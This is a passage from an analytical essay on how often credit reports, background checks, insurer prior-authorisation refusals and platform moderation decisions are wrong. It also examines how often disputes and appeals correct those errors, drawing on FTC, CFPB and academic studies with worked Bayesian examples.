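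The 2.2 percent is a fair answer for a lender that pulls a single report. But the FTC counted any error in information that affects scoring as material, and the bureaus corrected at least one such error in 399 reports, or 13.4 percent. Most of those reports are among the 97.8 percent called "materially accurate", because the correction did not change the tier. The CDIA also announced that 95 percent of consumers are "unaffected" by errors. That figure includes 77 people whose score changed without reaching a better tier. It also counts only effects on car loan tiers, although employers and landlords read reports too.

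In its final report on the subject, *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), the FTC prefers to count people rather than reports because lenders often combine a person's three reports and scores when they decide on credit. Someone with one bad report out of three may therefore be harmed by it. If serious errors fell on reports independently, a 2.2 percent rate per report would affect about 6.4 percent of people with three reports. The actual figure is 5.2 percent because some people had serious errors in more than one report. Of the 934 separate items that participants disputed and whose outcome is known, 376 appeared in the files of two or three bureaus.

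Critics of the industry usually cite the larger group, everyone whose report the bureaus corrected. Consumers Union's *Errors and Gotchas* (2014) put this group at about one in five people, or an estimated 40 million consumers. Howard Shelanski, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Economics, called the results "eye-opening numbers" when the agency released the study. One in five is the better measure of how often the files contain mistakes, but it overstates how often the mistakes cost anyone money, since 77 of the 206 people with a correction saw no change in any score.

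The 20 percent figure covers only people who had already found something to dispute, so it doesn't measure how common errors are. It does show that disputes are often about something important. In its 2015 report, the FTC slightly mislabels the figure as the chance for a consumer who identifies an error "and obtains a correction", but that chance is 25 percent. The Supreme Court met a similar problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the reversal rate for benefit decisions depended on whether one counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

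None of the four rates is e. To estimate e, the FTC would have needed to know how many reports contained something negative, and it did not count all the items in the reports. If 40 percent of the reports contained something negative, and all 65 serious errors were in those reports, the rate among them would be 5.5 percent instead of 2.2 percent. The 40 percent is a guess, but any figure below 100 percent raises the rate.

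Estimates from older studies vary widely. In 2004 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked people to check their own credit reports and found some mistake in 79 percent of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already criticised surveys of this kind because their samples were unrepresentative and they counted every inaccuracy, however trivial.

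At the other extreme, a study that the credit bureaus commissioned from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 1992 implied an error rate of only 0.24 percent. Andersen looked at people who had been refused credit, which is close to the right group for testing premise 2, that few adverse actions rest on errors. Only 8 percent of them asked for their report, and 3 percent of those who asked got the refusal reversed, which comes to 0.24 percent of all refusals. But this counts the reports of the 92 percent who never asked as correct. An error rate based on successful complaints leaves out uncorrected errors, so it cannot show that they are few.

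### How reliable the FTC's figures are

The FTC treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the disputed item. This can count too many errors, because bureaus must also change accurate items that nobody verifies. It can also count too few, because some of the disputed items that bureaus left unchanged may have been wrong. The bureaus changed nothing for 56 of the people who disputed, and left at least one disputed item unchanged for another 109. Scores rose on 6.6 percent of reports, but would have risen on 11.6 percent if every alleged error had been real and corrected. Under the strictest definition, which requires the bureaus to have addressed every item a person disputed, only 9.7 percent of participants had a confirmed error.

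When a participant disputed the same item with all three bureaus, the bureaus reached different outcomes 30.5 percent of the time. A change to a report is therefore only a rough sign that the original entry was wrong.

The study also missed most errors in the consumer's favour, because participants mainly disputed negative entries. Only 16 reports had a lower score after correction, and the FTC regards that number as a lower bound on errors that help people.

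Few people accepted the invitation, so those who did may not be typical. People who already suspect a mistake have more reason to take part, which would push the error rate up. But participants were younger and better educated than the general population, and younger and better-educated people in the study had somewhat fewer errors, which would push the rate down. The FTC compared participants with people who ignored the invitation and found them similar on most financial measures. It expected any bias to be modest but could not remove the effect of volunteering.

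Results depend heavily on the method. The Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a consulting group, published another study in 2011 with funding from the CDIA. The study's 2,338 participants checked 3,876 reports on their own, using a written guide. Corrections moved 0.5 percent of reports to a better tier, less than a quarter of the FTC's figure.

Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), writing for PERC in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy of U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, argue that the FTC and PERC results are very similar. Many PERC participants found possible errors but never disputed them, and adjusting for this raises PERC's rate to a little over 1 percent. The FTC attributes the rest of the gap partly to sampling, since 53 percent of PERC's participants had scores above 800 on the scale PERC used, compared with 42 percent of consumers nationally.

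PERC (2013) objected to the coaching in the FTC study because a participant embarrassed by a true debt might deny it to the associate and so report an error that does not exist. This is a reasonable worry about the 26 percent who alleged an error, but a weaker objection to the 5.2 percent, because a false denial would still have to get through the dispute process. The bureaus did reject a larger share of the coached disputes, changing 70 percent of the disputed reports in the FTC study and 86 percent in PERC's. But the FTC study found that a far larger share of the reports examined needed a change, 13.4 percent compared with roughly 4.7 percent in PERC's. People who check their own reports without help probably miss errors or don't bother to dispute them.

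Turner and colleagues also warn against comparing rates per report with rates per person, and list journalists and consumer groups who have done so. Their own abstract mistakenly gives the FTC's 2.2 percent as a share of participants, when it is a share of reports.

The data are old. According to a CDIA summary, 295 people had begun the study by December 2010, and the FTC planned to finish collecting data by October 2011. The industry has since changed some procedures. By the end of 2013, for example, consumers could upload documents to support a dispute, and lenders had to look at them. The FTC expected such changes to improve accuracy, but in its 2015 follow-up it returned to the original participants and did not measure the error rate again. The 2012 figures are therefore better evidence of how much the denominator matters than of how many credit reports are wrong today.

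### Errors in background checks

Criminal background checks can be tested against state police records (rap sheets), which link arrests and charges to a person by fingerprint. These records are a better test of accuracy than a credit bureau's response to a dispute. In a 2024 study in *Criminology*, Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University and Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland used them to test commercial background checks on 101 people in New Jersey.

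Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* describes how researchers compared each participant's official rap sheet with a report from a regulated background check company, of the kind an employer might use, and with results from an unregulated provider, such as a "people search" website. A false positive was a charge that the commercial source reported but the participant did not have, and a false negative was one the participant had but the source left out.

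The regulated check contained at least one false positive for 60 percent of participants, and the unregulated one for 50 percent. False negatives were more common, at 90 and 92 percent. Stewart attributes the errors to the companies linking records by name, alias and birth date instead of by fingerprint.

These rates do not apply to job applicants in general. Lageson and Stewart recruited people with criminal records who were willing to hand over their state rap sheets. Most applicants have no record, and the study included no such people, so it does not measure how often a background check reports a record for someone who has none. The study also covered only one state and one regulated company. Because a New Jersey rap sheet lists only New Jersey cases, a real conviction from another state could look like a false positive unless the researchers allowed for it.

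A longer criminal history also makes it more likely that a person's report contains at least one error. The New Jersey rap sheets collected for the project had an average of about 23 entries. If every report lists 23 charges and each charge has an independent 4 percent chance of being false, 61 percent of reports will contain at least one false charge. So the 60 percent could reflect a fairly low error rate per charge, or a few false matches that each brought in many charges.

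The study does show that a negative report can be wrong even when the person really has a record. One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier. He had once used an alias similar to one used by another man with a long record, and his background check listed that man's charges, including attempted murder. An employer might have overlooked the drug convictions but not the other man's charges.

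### Why errors gather among negative outputs

A false match nearly always adds negative information, so it can turn a clean report into a negative one. Because clean reports far outnumber negative ones, even a very low rate of false matches can make a large share of negative reports wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact share. Let b be the proportion of applicants who have a reportable record, r the proportion of those records that the system finds, and m the chance that it attaches a record to someone who has none. The share of negative reports that are wrong is then

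e = (1 − b)·m / ((1 − b)·m + b·r).

Suppose a company screens a million applicants, of whom 3 percent have a record. Its software finds 90 percent of these records and falsely matches 0.7 percent of the other applicants to a record. All these numbers are invented.

| | Has a record | Has no record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report shows a record | 27,000 | 6,790 | 33,790 |
| Report is clean | 3,000 | 963,210 | 966,210 |
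| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software makes 9,790 mistakes, so it is right 99 percent of the time. But 6,790 of the 33,790 negative reports, or 20 percent, are wrong because they belong to people with no record. Only 0.3 percent of the clean reports are wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because most reports are clean. A program that reported every applicant as clean, without searching anything, would be right 97 percent of the time.

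If employers in the example reject 40 percent of the people with negative reports, they reject 13,516 applicants, or 1.4 percent of the total. The first premise of the argument for later correction, that few outputs lead to adverse action, is therefore true. But a fifth of those rejections are mistakes, so the second premise, that few adverse actions rest on errors, is false. Evidence that most reports are harmless, or that most are accurate, cannot establish the second premise.

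The share of negative reports that are wrong also depends on how many applicants have records. The same software would be wrong in 44 percent of its negative reports if only 1 percent of applicants had a record, but in only 3 percent if 20 percent had one. An employer whose applicants rarely have records should therefore trust a negative report less, even if it buys from the same company as other employers. The 5 percent error rate in the earlier hiring case already assumes quite careful matching. If 5 percent of reports are negative, the company can falsely match only about one clean applicant in 380.

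The formula counts a report as correct if the person has any record. This overstates the software's accuracy in cases like that of the man with the alias, whose report would have been negative even if it were accurate, but was much worse than it should have been.

Credit reports show some of the same pattern. An entry about a debt in collection is always negative, and participants in the FTC study disputed 502 of them. In 413 of those disputes, the participant said the debt belonged to someone else, and the bureaus changed the entry in about half of these. Errors were also more common where scores were low. About 44 percent of the corrected reports had a score under 620, although only 38 percent of participants averaged under 680. This is partly because participants were looking for entries that hurt them. Errors also lower scores, and a report with many negative entries has more entries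 that could be wrong.

### Common names

The false match rate m is an average, and the rate is much higher for people with common names. Suppose a database holds the criminal records of 1,500 people with the same first name and surname, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 40 years, or about 14,600 days. An applicant with that name who was born in the same period and has no record has about a 10 percent chance of sharing a birth date with at least one of them. If only 15 people in the database had the name, the chance would be 0.1 percent.

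Looser matching makes false matches more likely. The company that checked Tyrone Henderson compared only the first three letters of his first name. If such a rule doubled the pool from 1,500 to 3,000 people, the chance of a false match would rise from 10 to 19 percent.

Suppose 5 percent of the million applicants in the Bayes example have very common names, and the software falsely matches one in ten of those who have no record. If the average false match rate is still 0.7 percent, the rate for everyone else is only about 0.2 percent.

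| | Common names | All other names |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Correct negative reports | 1,350 | 25,650 |
| False matches | 4,850 | 1,940 |
| Share of negative reports that are wrong | 78% | 7% |

People with common names make up 5 percent of the applicants but 71 percent of the false matches. When the software reports a record for one of them, the report is more likely to be wrong than right. An overall accuracy figure of 99 percent would be true, but it would not help an employer judge a negative report on someone with a very common name.

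Any community whose members share relatively few surnames will contain more people at this level of risk. Errors may also fall more heavily on some groups for reasons unrelated to names. In the FTC study, white participants were less likely to have an error that changed their score, even after the FTC's economists adjusted for credit score, age and education. The economists suspected that this was because non-white participants' reports contained more negative entries that could be wrong. Non-white participants had an average of 2.57 collection accounts, compared with 0.72 for white participants. The sample was too small to test this explanation properly.

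A false match caused by a shared name and birth date is also likely to recur, because every company that searches the database in the same way will get the same false record. Under this matching rule, an applicant whose namesake with a record was born on a different day will not be matched to that person, however often he applies. The man with the alias told Lageson and Stewart that he had always had trouble finding a decent job, and the other man's record had followed him for decades.

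## How many errors are found and fixed afterwards

The chance that an error is corrected, d in the break-even rule, depends on whether people report the errors that hurt them (premise 3) and whether operators fix the errors reported to them (premise 4).

The chance of correction, d, matters more when a correction undoes more of the harm. In the hiring case, a correction recovers half the harm, so raising d from zero to 100 percent lowers the value of targeted review from $36 to $18.60 per negative report, still far above its $5 cost. If a correction recovered all the harm, the same change would lower the value to 60 cents. A high chance of correction is therefore a good reason to skip review where a refund or a new loan offer fully repairs the harm, but a much weaker reason where the person has lost a job.

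### Five steps to a correction

An error is corrected only if the affected person learns that the output exists, recognises the mistake, contests it, and gets an investigation that leads to a correction. The correction must also last. A credit bureau, for example, can delete an item and receive it again the next month. The chance of a lasting correction is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each measured among the cases that passed the earlier steps.

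Suppose a company holds reports on a million people, and 100,000 of the reports contain a wrong negative item. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Chance | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the report | 60% | 60,000 |
| Recognises the error | 70% | 42,000 |
| Contests it | 50% | 21,000 |
| Gets it corrected | 60% | 12,600 |
| Keeps the correction | 95% | 11,970 |

An error has only a 12 percent chance of being corrected, even though none of these rates looks disastrous. The company receives disputes from 21,000 of a million people, or 2.1 percent, although 10 percent of the reports are wrong. It would receive the same number if only 21,000 reports were wrong and everyone affected complained. A low dispute rate therefore can't show that errors are rare, although companies have argued in court that it does.

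The example also shows how premise 4 differs from premise 3. Even if the company corrected every real error that people contested, the correction chance would rise only to 20 percent, because 79,000 of the 100,000 people never contest anything.

The CFPB estimated in a 2012 white paper that between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of people with active credit disputed an item on their credit reports in a year. The range is probably wide because the CFPB didn't know how many people contacted more than one credit bureau. Consumers contacted the three bureaus about eight million times in 2011, according to F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Credit Cards Dominate Consumer Reports*, a trade press summary of the white paper. The bureaus hold files on some 200 million people, so those contacts would represent 4 percent of them if each came from a different person, or about 1.3 percent if each person who disputed an item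 contacted all three bureaus.

In the FTC's 2012 accuracy study, by contrast, 21 percent of participants got a correction after someone went through their reports with them. If 3.9 percent of people disputed each year, and each had a real error that nobody had disputed before, it would take more than five years to reach 21 percent. At 1.3 percent a year, it would take 16 years, and most negative items have to come off a credit report after seven.

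This comparison makes premise 3 look weaker than it is, because the premise concerns only errors that hurt people. More than a third of the FTC participants whose reports were corrected saw no change in any score, so they would have lost little by ignoring the mistake. But people can also ignore errors that cost them money. Most of the refused borrowers in the 1992 Arthur Andersen study never asked for their report, which would have shown whether an error had caused the refusal.

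### How a bureau investigates

The CFPB (2012) found that credit bureaus resolved about 15 percent of disputed items themselves and passed the other 85 percent to furnishers, the companies that had supplied the information. Furnishers did not necessarily receive the documents people had sent as proof.

The CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) gives the fullest account of the dispute process. Equifax accepted the order that January without admitting or denying its findings. The company handled about 765,000 disputes a month. For most disputes about credit accounts and debts, the process had four stages.

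1. Someone turned the complaint into a code. People who used the website chose from a short list of descriptions, which corresponded to less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes. For letters and calls, an agent chose the code, and the procedures steered agents towards a few generic ones.
2. Equifax sent the furnisher a form through e-OSCAR, a system that it owns jointly with three other agencies. The form contained one or two codes and sometimes a line of text, which could be cryptic or garbled. Any documents from the consumer were meant to go with it.
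3. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code meaning that the item was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. It had no way to explain what it had checked.
4. Equifax carried out the instruction, in the vast majority of disputes without reviewing it.

This procedure can catch a typing mistake introduced between the furnisher and the bureau. It is much less useful when the furnisher's own records are wrong, because the furnisher compares the disputed entry with the same records that produced it. Such errors are more likely to be missed when the dispute is reduced to a generic code, because a collector can truthfully confirm that a debt exists and that the amount is right without checking whether it belongs to the person who complained.

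Consumers' documents could have exposed such mistakes, but Equifax's agents broke company policy by not reviewing most of the documents people uploaded. When agents did consider a document, they generally required it to show a full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. They rejected otherwise reliable documents that showed only part of the number. Equifax did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their evidence.

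Equifax presumed a repeat dispute frivolous if the person had already disputed the same item twice within 90 days and had nothing new to add. It had no adequate way to check whether the person was persisting because the earlier investigations had failed. Some of its letters reporting results were also misleading, stating both that Equifax had verified an item and that it had deleted it. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax sent about 250,000 people letters saying that an investigation was still going on when it had ended.

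Corrections did not always last. Equifax blocked a deleted item from returning only if the new entry matched the old one almost exactly. If a collector sold the debt, the buyer could get past the block by reporting the debt under its own name. The dispute process also created errors. A coding mistake in March 2022 duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 files.

To measure how often deleted items return, the FTC obtained new reports for 202 of the people who had won corrections in its accuracy study, about a year after the corrections. A deleted negative item had reappeared for two of them, or about 1 percent. This suggests that the last of the five steps is the most reliable, at least for credit reports at that time. But if half of Equifax's nine million disputes a year led to a deletion and 1 percent of the deleted items came back, about 45,000 would return every year.

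The order requires Equifax to offer consumers all of its dispute codes, show them examples of acceptable proof, and review furnishers' replies that make no sense. Equifax must also track which furnishers verify disputed data suspiciously often or receive repeat disputes, and remove data supplied by those with persistent problems. These rules make the investigation depend less on the furnisher, which may have made the mistake.

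Equifax also paid a $15 million penalty for the failures, which the CFPB traced back to at least October 2017. If Equifax handled 765,000 disputes a month throughout that period, the penalty came to about 23 cents per dispute. A proper investigation costs far more, so a company that expected only such a penalty would save money by not investigating. Private lawsuits and the cost of complying with the order make the incentive to investigate somewhat stronger.

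Equifax's rivals work at a similar scale. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica (2026). If those workers had looked at every item themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion has since added staff but would not tell ProPublica how many. In a continuing lawsuit, the CFPB alleges that Experian defers uncritically to furnishers, sends confusing notices and routinely fails to keep deleted items from reappearing (*First Amended Complaint*, 2025). Experian denies the allegations.

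### People who stop trying

At the end of the FTC's accuracy study, many participants had disputed items that the bureaus had left unchanged. About a year after first contacting them, researchers reached 121 of the 179 eligible people and asked whether they still believed the items were wrong. The FTC reported in 2015 that 37 of them, or 31 percent, now accepted the original information. The other 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong.

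The 37 show that a failed dispute often does not mean an error was left uncorrected. Some of the other 84 may have been mistaken, since nobody checked their claims independently. But half of them, 42 people, planned to abandon a total of 93 disputes although they still thought their report was wrong. They considered the item unimportant or had lost interest in 40 percent of these disputes, and lacked the time for another 23 percent.

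Poor communication probably contributed. Of the 121 people, 49 did not recall the bureau telling them that it had left an item unchanged. Another 56 recalled a notice, but 29 of them remembered no explanation in it. People may assume that a dispute succeeded if they hear nothing, and they can't tell what evidence would change the result if they get no reason. The group is small and the answers rely on memory, but everyone in it had unusual help with the original dispute, whereas ordinary consumers write their own letters.

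Repeated disputes do not always get an error corrected. ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit reports included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus, then complained through the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified it. On her fourth attempt, she sent TransUnion a certified letter with confirmation from the loan's account manager that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued in January 2026, and ProPublica (2026) reported in a follow-up article that TransUnion settled soon after her story appeared.

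Sheppard knew about the report, recognised the error, had proof and contested it four times. Few wronged people would do as much, yet the bureaus failed her at the investigation step.

### Disputes of accurate records

TransUnion was suspicious because credit repair firms charge people a fee to challenge negative items, including accurate ones. Disputes are free, and bureaus must delete any item that nobody verifies in time, so even a groundless dispute may succeed. A firm can therefore profit by sending thousands of dispute letters.

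Such disputes raise the apparent error rate, whereas unreported errors lower it. Suppose credit repair firms add 60,000 disputes of accurate items to the 21,000 disputes of real errors in the earlier example. The dispute rate rises to 8.1 percent, close to the true error rate of 10 percent, but only about a quarter of the disputes concern errors. The same rate could come from a company with many errors and few complaints, or from one with hardly any errors and many disputes from credit repair firms.

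The extra volume also makes it harder to handle the real disputes well. If the company rejects half of all disputes unread because they look suspicious, lasting corrections fall from 11,970 to about 6,000. If it reads them but deletes half of the accurate items that the firms contest, lenders lose 30,000 true records they need, more than twice the number of errors the company corrects.

It is unclear how many actual disputes are groundless, partly because the best public figures cover complaints to the CFPB instead of disputes to the bureaus. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company and records its response. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, or 88 percent of all complaints it received. In 2019 there were only about 150,000. The law firm Goodwin reports in *Credit Reporting* (2026) that the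 monthly number rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to a peak of more than 460,000 in October 2025.

The 5.8 million complaints came from a smaller number of people, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission. About 5.1 million of the complaints concerned the three large bureaus. The CFPB attributes the surge to credit repair firms, social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and AI tools that can write and file complaints. It also acknowledges that more people are using the system, and that people file more complaints at a time and return more often.

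The National Consumer Law Center disputes that credit repair explains the numbers. Its *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) notes that the CFPB reported in 2024 that only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints showed signs of an unauthorised third party. That figure probably understates the share of groundless complaints, since a firm can write a complaint for a customer to submit, and people can contest accurate debts without help. Experian has argued that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate, but a credit bureau has an interest in classifying them that way. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate concerns.

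In 2025, companies returned 63,200 complaints of all kinds citing unauthorised third parties, about 1 percent of those the CFPB had forwarded, and 469,800 citing suspected fraud. One of the three national credit bureaus, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90 percent of the fraud returns. If the three bureaus received similar numbers of fraudulent complaints, the fraud returns reflect that bureau's practice more than the honesty of the people complaining.

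### New conditions for complaining

In February 2026, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before they can complain. The notices warn that companies may ignore complaints from people who have not first disputed the item with the credit bureau. The credit bureaus' trade association, the CDIA, had asked for tighter rules in January, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies*.

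In June 2026, the CFPB announced wider changes to its complaint system, including two-factor authentication by email and mobile phone, clearer requirements for third parties to identify themselves, and planned address checks. It is also considering a new response category that would let credit bureaus return complaints from people who have not used the dispute process. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) calls the overhaul one of the most significant since the system opened in 2011.

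In 2025, consumers reported trying to resolve the problem with the company first in 88 percent of credit reporting complaints. This weakens the case for requiring them to dispute first, which is that it would send simple cases to the party that can fix them and leave the CFPB with the ones that remain unresolved.

Credit bureaus often disagree with consumers about whether there was an earlier dispute. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares their answers for complaints about inaccurate information and failed investigations. About 90 percent of consumers reported an earlier dispute. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in around 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in around 30 percent, while Experian's rate was at least as high as the consumers'. The three bureaus' customers are unlikely to differ that much, so record-keeping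 or definitions probably explain most of the gap between bureaus. The order against Equifax describes records of past disputes scattered across several systems.

If bureaus can return complaints on the basis of such records, some people will have to repeat a dispute they have already lost. If one wronged person in five gives up at this extra step, the chance of getting an error corrected through this route falls by a fifth. The checks will also deter some credit repair firms, so real complaints could get more attention. Which effect is larger depends on how many complaints are groundless, which nobody has established.

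It may also become harder to find out how many errors are found and fixed. In August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). Researchers and journalists have used those accounts to see what people were complaining about.

### Corrections when enforcement recedes

ProPublica used CFPB complaint data to examine how often each credit bureau gave complainants relief, which usually means changing a report. Experian gave relief in nearly 20 percent of complaints in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate was fairly steady for several years, then began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had dropped by about half by October. Equifax showed no similar decline.

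After new leadership took over the CFPB in February 2025, the agency froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including a lawsuit against TransUnion. In July 2024 it had also approved a case over TransUnion's dispute handling, but it never brought the case, and settlement talks stopped after the change of administration. Equifax had accepted its order days before the new president took office and must comply with it for five years.

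The bureaus explain the decline differently. They told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, and Experian said it investigates all legitimate ones. TransUnion said it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to a different internal channel. Some people may get corrections through that channel that the CFPB's data do not record.

An overall relief rate can stay high while one company's rate collapses, so ProPublica's figures don't necessarily conflict with the CFPB's annual report. According to that report, companies closed 40 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief. The CFPB also announced that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with such relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That number rose partly because the total number of complaints roughly doubled. Suppose the 5.1 million complaints about the bureaus were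 divided equally, at 1.7 million each. If Experian gave relief in 1 percent of its share, it would account for only 17,000 of the 2.1 million, and Equifax and TransUnion together would have given relief in about 61 percent of theirs.

The CFPB found in 2026 that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. When a company chose the wrong category, it most often recorded a complaint as closed with an explanation although the consumer had received relief. This makes Experian's reported level of relief hard to compare with Equifax's. Comparing each bureau with its own past is safer, but if Experian changed how it labels its responses in 2025, that change accounts for part of its reported decline.

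A relief rate also does not measure accuracy. A bureau that deleted whatever people contested would have a rate near 100 percent and would remove many true records. Some of Equifax's relief may have gone to credit repair customers, and some of Experian's refusals were surely correct. But a fall from 20 percent to below 1 percent is hard to explain by better sorting of valid complaints from groundless ones. For a rise in groundless complaints alone to have caused it, the number of groundless complaints per valid one would have had to grow about twentyfold, but total complaints only doubled.

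All three bureaus faced the same law and the same surge, so if the surge alone had lowered relief rates, Equifax's should have fallen too. The most obvious difference is the order, which gives Equifax a reason to keep investigating after the regulator's general threat has weakened. But there are only three companies, and two facts fit this explanation poorly. The order does not specifically cover complaints made through the CFPB, and Experian's rate collapsed while the CFPB was still suing it over its investigations.

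An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. In 2021, all three bureaus answered most complaints with administrative responses, which do not address the substance. After the CFPB criticised them in a 2022 report, all three began to answer most complaints individually, and relief rates eventually rose to about ten times their 2020 level. Because the bureaus changed together, a coincidence at one company can't explain the rise.

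Premise 4 therefore describes what operators do under pressure, and that pressure can disappear within a year. An operator or regulator relying on later correction should estimate d for a period of weak enforcement as well as for the present. In the hiring case, halving the correction chance from 30 to 15 percent raises the value of targeted review from $30.78 to $33.39. If corrections recovered all the harm, the same halving would raise the value from $25.38 to $30.69. A review built into the release process keeps most of its value in either case, although an operator under less pressure may neglect the review too.

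### Appeals against health insurers and online platforms

Other systems also rely on the affected person to object. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to people over 65. For many treatments, they require doctors to get approval first, which is called prior authorisation. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in 2026 that insurers decided nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and refused about 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed about 81 percent of those appealed.

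Of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 to a reversal. That 81 percent reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals, because patients and doctors choose which ones to appeal and are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. The other 885 could contain almost any number of errors. The table shows what different error rates among those 885 would imply if every reversal corrected an error.

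| Wrong among refusals without an appeal | Wrong among all refusals | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 100% |
| 4% | 13% | 72% |
| 40% | 45% | 21% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% |

The same appeal figures could come from a system that corrects every error or one that corrects only an eighth of them. To find out which, someone has to check refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did something close to this for a 2022 report, which examined a random sample of refusals by 15 large insurers in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

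If the 13 percent figure still held in 2024, the second row of the table would be about right, and appeals would correct most errors even though few people appeal. However, insurers often reverse a refusal because the doctor sends records that were missing the first time. Such a refusal may have been reasonable on the original evidence, so some of the 93 reversals did not correct an insurer's error, and the share of errors corrected is lower than 72 percent. The sample also comes from a different year and a limited set of insurers.

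These patients have help from their doctors, who know the coverage rules better than they do, often have staff who handle appeals, and may lose income if the insurer refuses to pay. Most job applicants have no such professional to help them when a background check produces a false match.

By contrast, contesting a decision on an online platform takes little effort. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online intermediaries, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove content or restrict an account. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms may not decide those complaints using automation alone. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024 and platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30 percent.

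Users contest only a small share of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms make each year. Many uncontested decisions concern spam, whose senders have little reason to appeal. Others make posts less visible without the affected users ever noticing. The overall appeal rate combines these cases, so it is a poor guide to either group.

A user who disagrees with the platform's answer can go to an independent dispute settlement body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Only the most determined users go to these bodies, and they probably have stronger cases than people who just clicked a button, so the higher rate does not show that platforms got most of their earlier answers wrong.

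The reversal rates of 30, 52 and 81 percent thus come from three groups selected in different ways. An operator can estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample of its negative outputs, including uncontested ones, against better evidence. It can then estimate d by comparing the errors in the sample with the corrections people obtained.

### Whether more appeals mean fewer errors

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that American law should give people a right to contest important decisions made by AI. European data protection law already gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Kaminski and Urban base their case on the American tradition of due process, which values a hearing both because it corrects mistakes and because it treats the person as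 someone entitled to answer. They consider versions of the right that range from precise rules to open standards, and from purely procedural rights to ones with substantive content.

The evidence on credit disputes supports Kaminski and Urban's concern with the design of the process. Consumers have had a right to dispute their credit reports since 1970, yet Equifax's process let it accept a furnisher's answer without looking at the consumer's proof. A right to contest does little for consumers if the bureau and the furnisher only exchange codes. Kaminski and Urban also propose the right in addition to rules that apply to a system in advance, so their argument does not support dropping review on the grounds that people can complain.

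Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is sceptical of a general right to have a human decide, partly because appeals can add errors. People with more money, education and time are more likely to appeal, and a human reviewer may be less accurate than the machine. Better-off people may then win reversals they should not get, while the machine's mistakes about poorer people go uncorrected. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

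Appeals can increase the total number of errors, as an invented example shows. A system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Only the 300 best-off people appeal, 30 of whom were wrongly refused. Reviewers reverse 60 percent of the wrong refusals they see and 20 percent of the correct ones. They fix 18 errors and make 54 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 136. The other 70 people who were wrongly refused, all poorer than those who appealed, get no help.

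The result depends on how carefully reviewers treat correct refusals. If they reversed only 2 percent of those, they would make about five new errors, and the total would fall to about 87. In general, if w is the share of appellants with a wrong refusal, v the share of wrong refusals that reviewers reverse, and x the share of correct ones that they reverse, appeals reduce the number of errors when

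w·v > (1 − w)·x.

If 10 percent of appealed refusals are wrong and reviewers reverse 60 percent of those, appeals reduce errors only if reviewers reverse fewer than 6.7 percent of the correct refusals they see. If mainly wronged people appeal, so that 80 percent of appealed refusals are wrong, appeals reduce errors even when reviewers reverse every correct refusal they see, because they correct an error in 48 percent of appeals and introduce one in only 20 percent.

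Huq's objection is therefore strongest for outputs that people cannot check for themselves, such as fraud scores, and weaker for false matches in background checks. But even with false matches, people use appeals unequally. An applicant who has time to write letters, a lawyer to call or a bank statement in the right format is more likely to get an error corrected than one who has none of these, so a single average for d does not show that it is close to zero for some people.

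## Whether a later correction undoes the harm

How far premise 5 holds, that the fix undoes the harm, depends on the recoverable share, u. This share covers only people who get a correction, because the correction chance already accounts for everyone else. If H is the harm that a wrong adverse action does when nobody ever corrects it, and X is the harm that remains after a correction, then
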